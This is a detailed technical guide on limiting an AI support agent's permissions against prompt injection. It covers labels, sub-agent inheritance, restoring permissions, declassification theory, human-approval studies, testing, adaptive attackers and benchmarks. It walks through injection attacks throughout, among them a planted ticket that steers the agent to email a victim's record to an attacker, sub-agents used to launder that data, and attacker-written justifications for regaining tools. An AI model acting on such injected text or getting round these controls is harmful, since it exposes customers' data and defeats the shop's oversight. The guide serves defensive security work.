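AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* asks for something close to a label trigger. Among the outcomes it wants are permission boundaries that "tighten when handling sensitive data or high-risk operations". Its eight steps for achieving this use other information:

| Steps in the guidance | What determines the permissions |
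|---|---|
| Generate policies from usage logs; review them every quarter | Past use of the role |
| Set a maximum for each role; restrict the gateway's role; set limits for the whole organisation | Rules fixed in advance |
| Issue credentials with session policies, lasting 15 to 60 minutes | The task, when the credentials are issued |
| Add conditions on requests | Region, resource tag, time and source network |
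| Grant higher permissions only when an operation needs them | The operation's start and end |

These limits are useful. A resource tag can keep the support agent out of the payroll database, and short-lived credentials reduce how long a stolen token works. But none of these limits depends on what the agent has read or done in the session. A request to send an email has the same region, tag, time and network before and after the agent reads a customer record, so these conditions produce the same result both times.

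The step for temporary higher permissions comes closest because it withdraws those permissions, but it does so when the operation finishes rather than when sensitive data arrives.

To narrow an agent's permissions automatically, a builder has to add labels on tool results, session state that the agent can't change, and triggers that the enforcement point checks before every call. The builder also needs a way to disable the agent's existing credentials when a trigger fires.

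AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, a companion page, calls for authorising every tool call against a declared policy before the call runs. The builder can do the check at this step by including the session's labels and counts in the authorisation decision.

Issuing narrower credentials to an agent doesn't cancel the wider ones it already has. If the agent holds a newly issued 60-minute credential and can call the database directly, it could make up to 7,200 calls at two a second, even while the gateway refuses all of its requests. If only the gateway holds the credential, the agent loses access on its next call.

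### Sub-agents must inherit the session state

Suppose the support agent has read the attacker's ticket and the victim's record, and the gateway has withdrawn send_email. The agent then creates a sub-agent and tells it to email the victim's address to the attacker. If the sub-agent starts with an empty read history and its own tools, including send_email, it sends the email. The sub-agent hasn't read the ticket or the customer record, but its instructions contain information from both.

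Surapani and colleagues separate authority, meaning who gave the sub-agent its permissions, from information, meaning where the text it received came from. In the attack, the shop may have legitimately authorised a mailing sub-agent to send email, but the email is still unsafe because of where its contents came from.

A few rules cover both relationships:

- A new sub-agent starts with its parent's labels and at most its parent's current permissions.
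- Labels travel with every later message between the two.
- If the parent reads the sub-agent's answer, it takes on the answer's labels. ELBA's sealed values let a parent pass an answer on without reading it.
- Calls by the parent and its sub-agents add to the same counts.
- When the shop revokes the parent's authority, the sub-agents lose theirs too.

The simplest way to apply most of these rules is to have all the agents in a task share one session state. Shi and colleagues did something similar with Progent, placing a single policy over a coordinator and six specialist agents working for the same user. The policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. OpenAgentFlow blocked unsafe reuse of data across agents and applications while allowing a safe sequence, but Chen and colleagues tested only three sequences, with 14 steps in total.

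Sharing one state among sub-agents causes more false triggers. If one sub-agent reads a hostile web page, all the others lose permissions, including those that never received anything from it. Separate states avoid this but require the gateway to handle every message between the agents. If the agents can also exchange data through a shared file, the labels have to be stored with the file.

A sub-agent can safely start without the old session's restrictions if ordinary software creates it with fixed instructions, none of them written by the old session's model, and passes it only trusted data, such as an authenticated customer number. It then has no connection to the earlier context, so it amounts to a new session.

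Revoking authority down a chain of agents is harder than passing labels down it. Some systems let an agent create a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, and the sub-agent can then do the same for another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because the issuer has no immediate way to reach every token in the chain. Standards for sending security alerts between services may help. The proposal for crypto-bound tokens would let an organisation revoke any branch of the chain, but checking a token takes longer as the chain gets deeper. The shop can avoid most of this by routing every sub-agent's calls through the same gateway and giving sub-agents no tokens of their own.

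## Restoring permissions

A restriction can end once the reason for it is gone. If the support agent loses read_customer_record because it read too many records in an hour, a sliding window or a refilling budget restores the tool automatically once the agent slows down. If the agent loses send_email because it has read a ticket and a customer record, waiting doesn't help, because both are still in its context.

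In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack on a coding assistant, the assistant again requests permission to open a public pull request fifteen minutes after losing its access to private code. Its budget has begun to refill, but the issuer denies the request because the session once had access to private code.

A limit on harvesting combines both kinds of restriction. The agent can resume reading records once its pace has fallen, but its outgoing email must stay on hold. The shop therefore needs a separate condition for restoring each permission, rather than one for each trigger.

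### Starting a new session

Meta's switch can't be reversed within a session, but starting a new session discards the context and the data in it. A reset is safe if the agent can't trigger it, nothing carries the old data over, and the new session doesn't have to read the same data again.

Under elastic least privilege, only the issuer can create sessions, which meets the first condition. In LLMbda, the language Garby and colleagues used for their banking agent, a program may clear its conversation with the model, but the empty conversation takes on the label of whatever influenced the decision to clear it. If text in an untrusted ticket led to the reset, the new conversation starts out untrusted. A reset on a fixed schedule, such as after every ticket, avoids this because the ticket's text does not influence the reset.

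The second condition fails if the agent has a memory that outlasts the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's "Memories" in which the injected instruction was in the memory store, so starting a new conversation didn't remove it. Kim and colleagues note that agents often store memories in a form that can be searched by meaning. An agent can therefore retrieve an attacker's text whenever a later task resembles the one in which it saved that text.

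Old data can also remain in a draft file, a cached tool result, a sub-agent that is still running, or a summary passed from the old session to the new one. The shop has to delete these or, as with saved notes, keep their labels attached.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for the support agent. A new session answering the same order question will read the same ticket and record, so it will lose send_email again. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository. Each new session must read the private code, and then it can't write to the public repository. They conclude that such work needs either a single-use exception that the owner approves or a trusted hand-off that gives a separate session sanitised input.

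### Passing on a checked result

In a hand-off, the old session passes on a structured result instead of text, and ordinary software checks it. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that has to put a category from an untrusted email into the subject line of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted text. The agent works as follows:

1. It opens a separate, empty conversation and asks the model there to classify the email.
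2. It matches the answer to a short list of categories fixed in advance.
3. It endorses the matched category, which the email tool then accepts.

An attacker who controls the email can change which category appears but can't add any words of his own. A choice among *n* categories gives him at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, or three bits for eight categories.

By the same calculation, a hijacked agent that chose categories to encode a secret could disclose at most three bits per reply. A seven-digit phone number contains about 23 bits, so eight replies could reveal one. The shop therefore has to limit the number of replies as well as their size.

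A structured result is safe to pass on if every permitted value would be acceptable even when chosen by an attacker. A category in a subject line probably meets this condition. A yes-or-no decision to pay a refund does not, even though it is only one bit, because an attacker who controls that bit can trigger the payment. A free-text "summary" field also fails, because it can contain injected instructions.

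### Declassification and endorsement in practice

Endorsing a result raises its integrity label, and declassifying it lowers its confidentiality label. A trusted component must make these two decisions separately, because a check that a ticket contains no instructions doesn't establish who may see a customer's address. LLMbda enforces this separation by letting an endorsement change only the integrity part of a label, and Garby and colleagues prove that no endorsement can cause secret data to reach a public output.

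Session flags lack this protection. The support agent loses send_email only when both flags are up, so clearing either one restores the tool. If a staff member reads the ticket and endorses it as harmless, the agent can email anyone while a customer's record is still in its context. The shop should either keep a restriction on recipients or ask the person endorsing the ticket to approve releasing the record too.

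An endorsement is most reliable when it depends on a fact that the attacker can't supply. Suppose a customer writes that she has returned a pair of shoes and wants a refund. The payment system could permit issue_refund if the warehouse has scanned the parcel, and take the amount and the payee from the original order. Her ticket then only prompts the check. If she writes instead that the shoes never arrived, the shop may have no independent fact to check, in which case a person has to decide.

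### Why the agent can't justify its own request

Many designs would let the agent ask for a permission back and explain why it needs it. This conflicts with a property that Zdancewic and Myers (2001) introduced in *Robust declassification*. Under that property, a system may release secrets on purpose, but an attacker must not be able to influence what it releases or whether it releases anything.

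The property compares two attackers. A passive attacker only observes the system, while an active one also changes untrusted data. If declassification is robust, the active attacker learns nothing that the passive one would not have learned. The designer then has to examine only what the system releases when nobody interferes, and doesn't have to imagine every possible attack. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a program of one line, which in simplified form is:

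```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret and anyone can read *y*. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases the secret, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* controls which secret it releases. The declassification is robust only if an attacker can do neither.

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) turns the comparison into a formal test. A program passes if, for every active attacker, there is a passive one with whom it produces the same trusted outputs and leaks the same information. Suppose a program publishes *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret and *u* is an untrusted number that starts at zero. A passive attacker sees only zero, but an active one can set *u* to 1 and read the secret, so the program fails.

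Suppose the support agent has read the attacker's ticket and the victim's record, and asks for send_email back, writing, "The customer has confirmed her identity and needs her delivery details urgently." The injected note may have determined whether the agent asked, as well as the recipient, the data and the justification. If the component that restores permissions grants the request because of that text, the attacker controls both *x* and *z*. Using a second model to judge the justification doesn't make the release robust, because the attacker's words still influence the verdict.

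The component should decide from facts that the ticket can't change, such as the session state, the customer's login identity, and the list of people who may read the record. The agent's request can start the check but shouldn't count as evidence.

The coding agent Claude Code applies part of this idea in "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. Adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Even without that text, it missed 17% of 52 such actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer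 request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Strict robustness is too restrictive for a support desk. Every reply depends on a ticket, which is untrusted, so the ticket always influences whether the shop releases anything. Myers and colleagues found the same problem in other useful programs and proposed qualified robustness, which gives untrusted data a limited influence through explicit endorsements. The shop could endorse the fact that a logged-in customer has asked about her own order, and let only that fact cause a release.

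Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a release is wise. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that always publishes its secret, which is perfectly robust because no attacker can change what it does.

The definition in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) also doesn't cover programs that endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then declassify it. Suppose the attacker's ticket asks the shop to set his delivery address to "the same address as Ms Lee's account". The agent looks up her address, and the shop endorses the result as information he supplied about himself. When he later asks what address the shop has for him, it sends him Ms Lee's. This looks harmless because the shop appears to be sending a customer his own record.

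*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) addresses this with a matching rule called transparent endorsement, under which secrets must not influence what the system endorses. In Kanniwadi and Myers's informal version, a system may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read it. The attacker couldn't read Ms Lee's address, so the shop should not have accepted it as his.

### What approval figures show

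A person can approve one action, such as sending a particular email, or a wider grant, such as use of send_email for the rest of the session. Approving one action is safer because the person can see everything that will happen. The enforcement point must then use exactly the text and recipient the person saw. A wider grant also covers emails the agent hasn't written yet, while the attacker's note is still in its context. It should therefore name the permitted recipients and expire with the task, and it shouldn't clear the labels.

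In Anthropic's March 2026 article on auto mode, John Hughes wrote that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, but he didn't describe how this was measured. The figure shows that users seldom refuse, but not that they approve dangerous commands. Users could have reached 93% by refusing only the harmful commands, if those made up 7% of the total, or by approving nearly everything without reading it.

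Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, more direct test of attention, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. In each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

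People caught only six commands that the classifier had missed, so the human check added almost nothing. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

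Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Staff who check emails to real customers may well be more careful. But a result of 13.6% is low enough that a shop should test its reviewers before relying on them.

There is less evidence on whether batched or better-explained requests help. The same article reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan is somewhat like a batch of requests, since it shows several steps together with their purpose. The difference suggests that people examine a whole proposal more closely than a single command. However, a user may reject a plan because it solves the problem badly, so the difference doesn't show that people would notice an attack.

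Parkinson and colleagues leave open how to design requests to restore permissions. They propose a study that would compare single prompts with batched, explained ones, and measure how often owners approve malicious requests and how long each decision takes. They also recommend that the issuer write the explanation from the task, the permissions requested and the session's history. If the agent wrote it, an attacker could use an injected instruction to get a message directly to the owner.

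Frequent prompts also lead people to grant broader permissions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A shop that wants its staff to read each request has to keep requests few, so it needs safe ways for the agent to send most emails without asking.

### Sending the support agent's email

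The support agent has read a ticket and a customer record and can no longer use send_email, but the customer still needs an answer. The shop has three reasonable ways to send it.

With a fixed template, the agent chooses one of eight standard replies, such as "Your order is on its way." Ordinary software fills in the order number and delivery date from the database and sends the message to the logged-in customer's address on file. The model writes none of the text and doesn't choose the recipient. If the attacker's ticket hijacks the agent, the attacker receives a standard message about his own orders.

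The agent has read the victim's record and could still leak up to three bits of it through its choice of template. The shop can prevent this by making the agent choose the template after it reads the ticket but before it opens any record.

One way to restore permission to send email is to start a clean second session. The first session passes it a question type from a fixed list, and the ticket system supplies the customer's number from her login. The second session also receives instructions written by staff, then reads the customer's record and writes the email. Because it never reads the ticket, its untrusted flag stays unset and it keeps access to send_email. The wrapper has to leave the untrusted notes field out of the record, and the enforcement point should still accept only the customer's own address as the recipient.

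This produces a more natural answer than a template, and it can deal with two delayed orders in one message. But the new session can't respond to a detail that appears only in the ticket, such as a request to leave the parcel with a neighbour. If it opens the ticket to check for such details, it loses the same permissions the first session did.

In a human check, the agent drafts the email and a member of staff approves it. The approval screen should use the session state to show who filed the ticket, whose records the session has read and who will receive the message. In the attack, the record belongs to one customer and the email goes to another. Software can detect that mismatch and block the email without relying on the reviewer to notice it.

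| | Fixed template | Clean second session | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the email | Ordinary software | A model that hasn't read the ticket | The original agent |
| What the first session passes on | A choice of template | A question type | The whole draft |
| Result of the attacker's ticket | A standard message about his own orders | An email about his own orders | A draft that software or staff must stop |
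| Main weakness | Covers only expected questions | Can't use details from the ticket | Depends on attention, and takes time |

All three depend on the shop having identified the customer correctly, but they create very different amounts of work. If the agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and each check takes 30 seconds, reviewing every email would take about 42 hours of staff time a day. If templates and second sessions could answer nine in ten tickets, reviewing the remaining 500 would take about four hours. Staff would then see mostly unusual tickets, where their judgment is more useful and they have more reason to read closely.

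## Testing whether the triggers work

The shop doesn't yet know whether templates and second sessions would answer nine tickets in ten, or whether its triggers would stop the theft. Both depend on how real tickets interact with the shop's particular model and labels, so the shop has to test both.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions completed | Attacks whose harmful action took effect ÷ valid attacks |
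| Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks finished correctly ÷ all legitimate tasks |
| False triggers per task | Times a trigger fired during legitimate tasks ÷ legitimate tasks |
| Calls admitted after a trigger fires | Forbidden calls that a resource carried out after the trigger fired, as an average and a maximum |
| Approvals requested | Requests to a person ÷ tasks |
| Added delay | Time per task with triggers, minus time for the same task without them |

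The mail server and the payment system hold the best evidence of harm, since an agent may claim to have sent an email that never left. The shop should also count harmful requests that got past one layer before another stopped them, because counting only completed harm would miss the first layer's failures. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 trials, a failure rate of about a fifth, though none of the drafts took effect.

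Agents can fail tasks for reasons other than a false trigger. *APEX* (2026), which tests another defence for agents, reports that agents failed the user's task in 813 of 5,486 attack cases. In 597 of those failures, the defence had blocked nothing the task needed. A false trigger may also do no harm. If the shop's trigger only restricts email to the customer's own address, it fires on every honest order question, but the reply still goes out. False triggers that blocked a necessary call are therefore worth counting separately.

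Some published measures don't show whether an agent finished its work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, defines utility as the share of harmless recorded sessions that the system allows.

Crashed runs need a separate count, because a crash also prevents an attack. *PACE* (2026) reports four counts with every rate: the cases that met the criterion, the valid cases, the invalid cases and the technical failures.

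The shop can test a trigger by using a simple script in place of the model. The script sends harmless test calls at a steady two per second, sets off the trigger, and keeps sending them. The shop then counts how many forbidden calls the resource accepted after the trigger fired. It should repeat the test with parallel calls, with a sub-agent, and while one gateway restarts.

### Why attack success is not enough

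A system that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero. So does a support agent that nobody has switched on.

The problem also affects serious designs. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that labels data much as FIDES does but also helps the agent recover from refusals. When it refuses a call, it lists the permitted ways forward, such as an approval for that one call. The agent can also read untrusted data in a temporary branch, which the system then discards. The researchers tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their set of 20 long office workflows, and then removed parts of it. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

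| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 0 |
| Without temporary branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| Without the list of ways forward | 35% | 0 |

Attack results alone don't distinguish the three versions. *MetaPermit* (2026) measures the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. This combined measure is a useful headline figure, but the shop still needs the separate rates to find out what went wrong.

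An unprotected agent should face the same attacks, because a zero success rate means little if the attacks also fail without the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with a small open model. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without Progent. The model read the injected text and ignored it, so those tasks provided no evidence about the defence. In Bench-Corp, by contrast, 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded when the researchers left the policies open.

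### Four steps to a working system

The cheapest test is to replay recorded sessions. The team runs the triggers over old logs and notes where they would have fired. No model has to run, so the team can compare several thresholds on exactly the same tool calls.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules and tested them on recordings from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each rule required an approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or an email. In recordings of GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 legitimate runs (29.3%). The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of these types.

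A rule that used the session's history did better. It flagged a payment only if the payee hadn't appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, this cut the share of legitimate runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also cut the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70%. The banking tasks included only 25 legitimate runs, but the researchers found the same improvement when they pooled 700 runs from many models.

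Replay can also show whether a trigger fires early enough. The five general rules produced a warning before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks and at that call in another 18%. No rule fired in the remaining 30%.

A replay is reliable only until a trigger first fires in each session. After that, a live agent would have received a refusal and might have stopped, retried or chosen a more powerful tool, and the log can't show which. The log also has to contain the right fields. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve for each event, including the time, session, recipient, data source and any approval. A team that doesn't have these fields should start recording them before it does anything else.

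In the second step, the triggers run on live work in report-only mode, as Microsoft advises organisations to do when they start using Entra rules. This covers current tickets and the current model, and measures the delay that the checks themselves add. It can't measure approvals or how the agent reacts to refusals.

Next, the shop injects attacks into a test copy with invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing outside. This time the triggers refuse calls. The attacks should include theft, wrongful refunds, slow harvesting across many tickets, and attempts to misuse each way of restoring a permission. The shop should finalize its rules before the final run, as PACE did. If an attack succeeds and the shop changes a rule, it should rerun the old attacks and add new ones, because the changed rule may work only against the old set.

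Finally, the shop enforces the triggers on a small, random share of real work. It should assign whole customers rather than single tickets, because some of its counts last for weeks. At 1% of 5,000 tickets a day, the test covers about 700 tickets in two weeks. Comparing these with an equal number of other tickets gives the shop roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the task completion rate from 90% to 85%.

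The shop should write down in advance which results would stop the rollout:

| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Replay | The triggers miss an attack the shop already knows about, or would send staff more tickets than they can read |
| Report-only mode | False triggers run at more than twice the replay rate, or a resource's log contains a call that the enforcement point never recorded |
| Injected attacks | A harmful action takes effect, or the unprotected agent resists every attack |
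| Small share of work | Completed tasks fall by more than five percentage points, approvals exceed the staff time available, or a forbidden call gets through |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. An agent that handles medical records would justify stricter ones.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop runs 100 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting that equal to 5% gives

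*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

A true rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For other numbers of attacks, dividing three by the number gives a good approximation. The table gives the highest true rate compatible with each result:

| Successful attacks | Of 100 | Of 300 | Of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
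| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 0.35% |

If an attacker can keep trying, a 3% success rate gives him an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 600 Bench-Corp runs with APPA, which would put the true rate below 0.5% if the runs were independent. But they used the same 20 workflows for every model and repetition, and they warn that repetitions are not independent tasks. If repeating a workflow added no information, the sample would be 20 and the limit about 14%. The right limit is between the two, probably not close to either. Thirty reworded copies of one injected note are also not independent tests, so the shop learns more from testing varied attacks than from testing many similar ones.

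A model's results also vary between identical runs. *AgentCap* (2026) tests its defence on AgentDojo's current 97 tasks and 949 attack cases, but runs each condition once, so it reports no variation between runs. Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller selection three times. Repeated runs help show how much of the difference between two configurations is noise, but they don't make the attacks more diverse.

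The rate of false triggers is easier to estimate because legitimate work is plentiful. A day of 5,000 tickets without a false trigger would indicate a rate below 0.06%, at least for tickets like that day's.

### Attackers who adapt

The confidence calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker chooses his own attacks, can learn from failures, and needs only one that works. Testing against a fixed set therefore tends to understate the risk, and more so once the attacks are public and developers have tuned their defences against them.

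*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero. A later comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found smaller but still large increases, with some low rates rising to as much as 50%.

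These defences mostly tried to make the model resist attacks or recognise hostile text. Enforcement outside the model should be harder to defeat, because persuading the model doesn't change the rule. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. Every defence it tested that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an automated attacker, while a filter in ordinary software that checked each response before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the filter protected a few planted secrets, which are much harder to paraphrase than a customer's circumstances.

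Narisetty and colleagues got a similar result with Progent. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without it, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attacks were designed with Progent in mind. They caution that the last figure comes from one handwritten attack design tested against a weak model, and that the design may have been poor. With Progent, average task completion under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

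An adaptive test that fails can be equally uninformative. *RAISED* (2026) reports one in which the attacking program never received enough feedback to improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, which seems right.

Testing against an adversary can also expose a flaw that doesn't show up in ordinary sessions. Kekatos and colleagues simulated an attacker who could write into the history that their payment rule relied on. The rule then missed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. A stricter version, which used only the results of lookups the agent itself had made, missed none of them. On the original recordings, the two versions scored the same.

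So the support desk's testers should know the rules, have several accounts and be able to try repeatedly over days. The shop should report the attack success rate for different numbers of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks, but the single-attempt figure was still a poor guide to the risk. The fixed set remains useful for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

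### Triggers that outsiders set off on purpose

An attacker may want the triggers to fire. If a ticket with injected instructions makes the agent open too many records, the agent loses tools and an honest customer has to wait. A competitor or a disgruntled customer could do this without stealing anything. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that outsiders can also deny service by attacking the guardrail itself if it uses a model.

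In the logs, such a campaign would probably look like this:

- Triggers rise much faster than the number of tickets.
- A few authors, or many newly opened accounts, cause most of them.
- The sessions stop after the trigger fires, with no attempt to send data or obtain money.
- The firings cluster at busy times or on rules that affect many customers.

None of these signs is conclusive. After a product recall, thousands of honest customers may send similar tickets and set off the same rule. Staff need to read a sample of the tickets before they block anyone.

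The best protection is to keep each restriction narrow. A ticket should be able to restrict only its own session, and a count of refusals should restrict only the author who caused them. In Fernandez's demonstration, refusals from an injected request triggered a five-minute lockout that also stopped the agent's other work. A count across the whole database is still necessary to detect harvesting from many accounts. When that count passes its threshold, the system could alert a person and slow reads of records that don't belong to the ticket's author, while customers asking about their own orders get normal service.

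The shop also has to protect its staff's time. An attacker who files 300 tickets a day, each needing a 30-second check, takes up two and a half hours of staff time daily. Giving each author a separate queue and limiting how many drafts each can put before staff prevents him from delaying everyone else. Fixed templates should keep working throughout, since they don't depend on the permissions he can remove.

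If a check takes too long, the enforcement point should refuse that call but let the rest of the session continue. If a trigger keeps firing, staff should find the cause before raising its threshold, because a higher threshold may be what the attacker wants.

### When thresholds go out of date

A threshold fits the workload the shop measured, and a new model can change that workload. In the earlier example, tasks read four records on average, and a limit of ten produced 14 false triggers a day. If a new model double-checks its answers and reads six on average, the same formula gives 213 a day. If a more efficient model reads only two, false triggers almost disappear and nobody complains, but the limit is now looser than it needs to be. A limit of seven would stop only about five legitimate tasks a day and reduce what an attacker could take.

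When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, the same five rules fired in between 16.7% and 34.8% of legitimate runs, depending on which of 22 models had produced them. For runs by GPT-4o, the rate ranged from 11.1% in travel to 79.2% in banking across AgentDojo's four types of task. These rules flag types of action and don't count calls, and the samples are small. Even so, an organization that changed its agent's model or gave the agent a new kind of job would be unwise to rely on its old false-trigger rate.

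| What changes | What to re-measure |
|---|---|
| Model or system prompt | Everything, using new sessions, because old recordings reflect the old model's choices |
| Tool, or the fields it returns | Labels, call counts, and attacks that combine it with the existing tools |
| Kind of task or customer | Call counts, false triggers and approvals for that group |
| Classifier | False flags and missed items |
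| Gateway or credential system | Calls admitted after a trigger fires, and added delay |
| Nothing known | False triggers daily, and the attack set every quarter |

The daily check catches unannounced changes, such as a vendor's update to a model. If the shop expects 14 false triggers a day and they occur independently, it would see more than 25 on only about one day a year. A day like that is worth investigating, and so is a week with almost no false triggers. When the system changes, the shop should run report-only mode again to set new thresholds, and keep enforcing the old rules until those thresholds are ready.

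### What published benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Attacks | Limits on call volume | Long sessions | Restoring permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Yes | No | No; one user message per run | No |
| STAC, 483 recorded attack chains | Yes | No | Several user messages | No |
| τ-bench, simulated customer service | No | No | About seven user messages | Approvals only |
| ToolPrivBench | No | No | No; five turns | No |
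| Bench-Corp | Yes | No | Many steps | Yes, in part |

None of these benchmarks tests a trigger based on the number or pace of calls. Replaying AgentDojo or STAC couldn't test a pace limit either, because neither has timestamps, according to Kekatos and colleagues. They tested one such rule, which fires on the third change to a device within six hours, but only on short logs they wrote themselves. Like Fernandez's scripted tests, this test establishes that the software can apply such a rule, but not how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

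Approvals are almost as scarce in the attack benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user cannot approve anything after the initial request, and in STAC an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. τ-bench has no attacks, but in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded conversations the user agreed to a change before the agent made it. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks, which would help a good deal.

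Bench-Corp comes closest to testing restoration. Its workflows continue after a sensitive or untrusted read, so a system that can't recover fails the later steps. Kravchenko and colleagues avoided AgentDojo partly because its tasks usually end soon after the read. But APPA's approvals cover single calls, and Bench-Corp doesn't test whether an agent misuses a permission restored for the rest of a session or after a waiting period. APPA's developers also designed the 20 workflows themselves. The FIDES configurations compared with APPA let through 26% to 35% of Bench-Corp attacks, but their policies omitted several conditions that the workflows test, so this is weak evidence against FIDES itself.

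These tests don't cover sessions lasting hours or days, data harvesting spread across sessions, false triggers from volume limits in real traffic, or outsiders who deliberately trigger those limits. An organization that relies on any of these controls has to gather its own evidence on these cases.

### A scorecard for two configurations

The shop tests two ways of handling order questions. In configuration A, the agent loses send_email after reading both a ticket and a customer record, and staff approve its draft. In configuration B, the agent keeps send_email but can write only to the address on file, and staff take over if it needs a second customer's record. Both configurations send every refund to staff, so the scorecard leaves refunds out. The figures are invented and cover 1,000 legitimate tickets, of which 600 need a customer record, and 300 varied attacks.

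| Measure | A: staff approve drafts | B: restricted recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that disclosed a customer's details | 2 of 300 (true rate up to 2.1%) | 0 of 300 (up to 1.0%) |
| Attacks that sent a customer a misleading email | 1 of 300 (up to 1.6%) | 5 of 300 (up to 3.5%) |
| Legitimate tickets completed | 950 | 950 |
| Completed without staff | 380 | 905 |
| False triggers per ticket | 0.60 | 0.65 |
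| False triggers that blocked a necessary call, per ticket | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Approvals requested per ticket | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Most forbidden calls admitted after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Typical delay added to an order question | 20 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

An unprotected agent disclosed details in 120 of the same 300 attacks and completed 955 tickets. This shows that the attacks work and that neither configuration leaves many tickets unfinished.

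At 5,000 tickets a day and 30 seconds per approval, A takes 25 hours of staff time a day and B takes about two. B has slightly more false triggers, but nearly all of them only restrict the recipient to the person who should get the email anyway. The differences in successful attacks are small enough to be due to chance. The misleading emails still need attention, which is a reason to add the ban on links.

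B nevertheless fails the test. Its gateway keeps using the old list of permitted recipients for up to a second after the agent reads a record, and the script got two emails through to an outside address in that time. The shop should make the gateway update the list before releasing the record, run the script and the attacks again, and only then try B on 1% of its customers.
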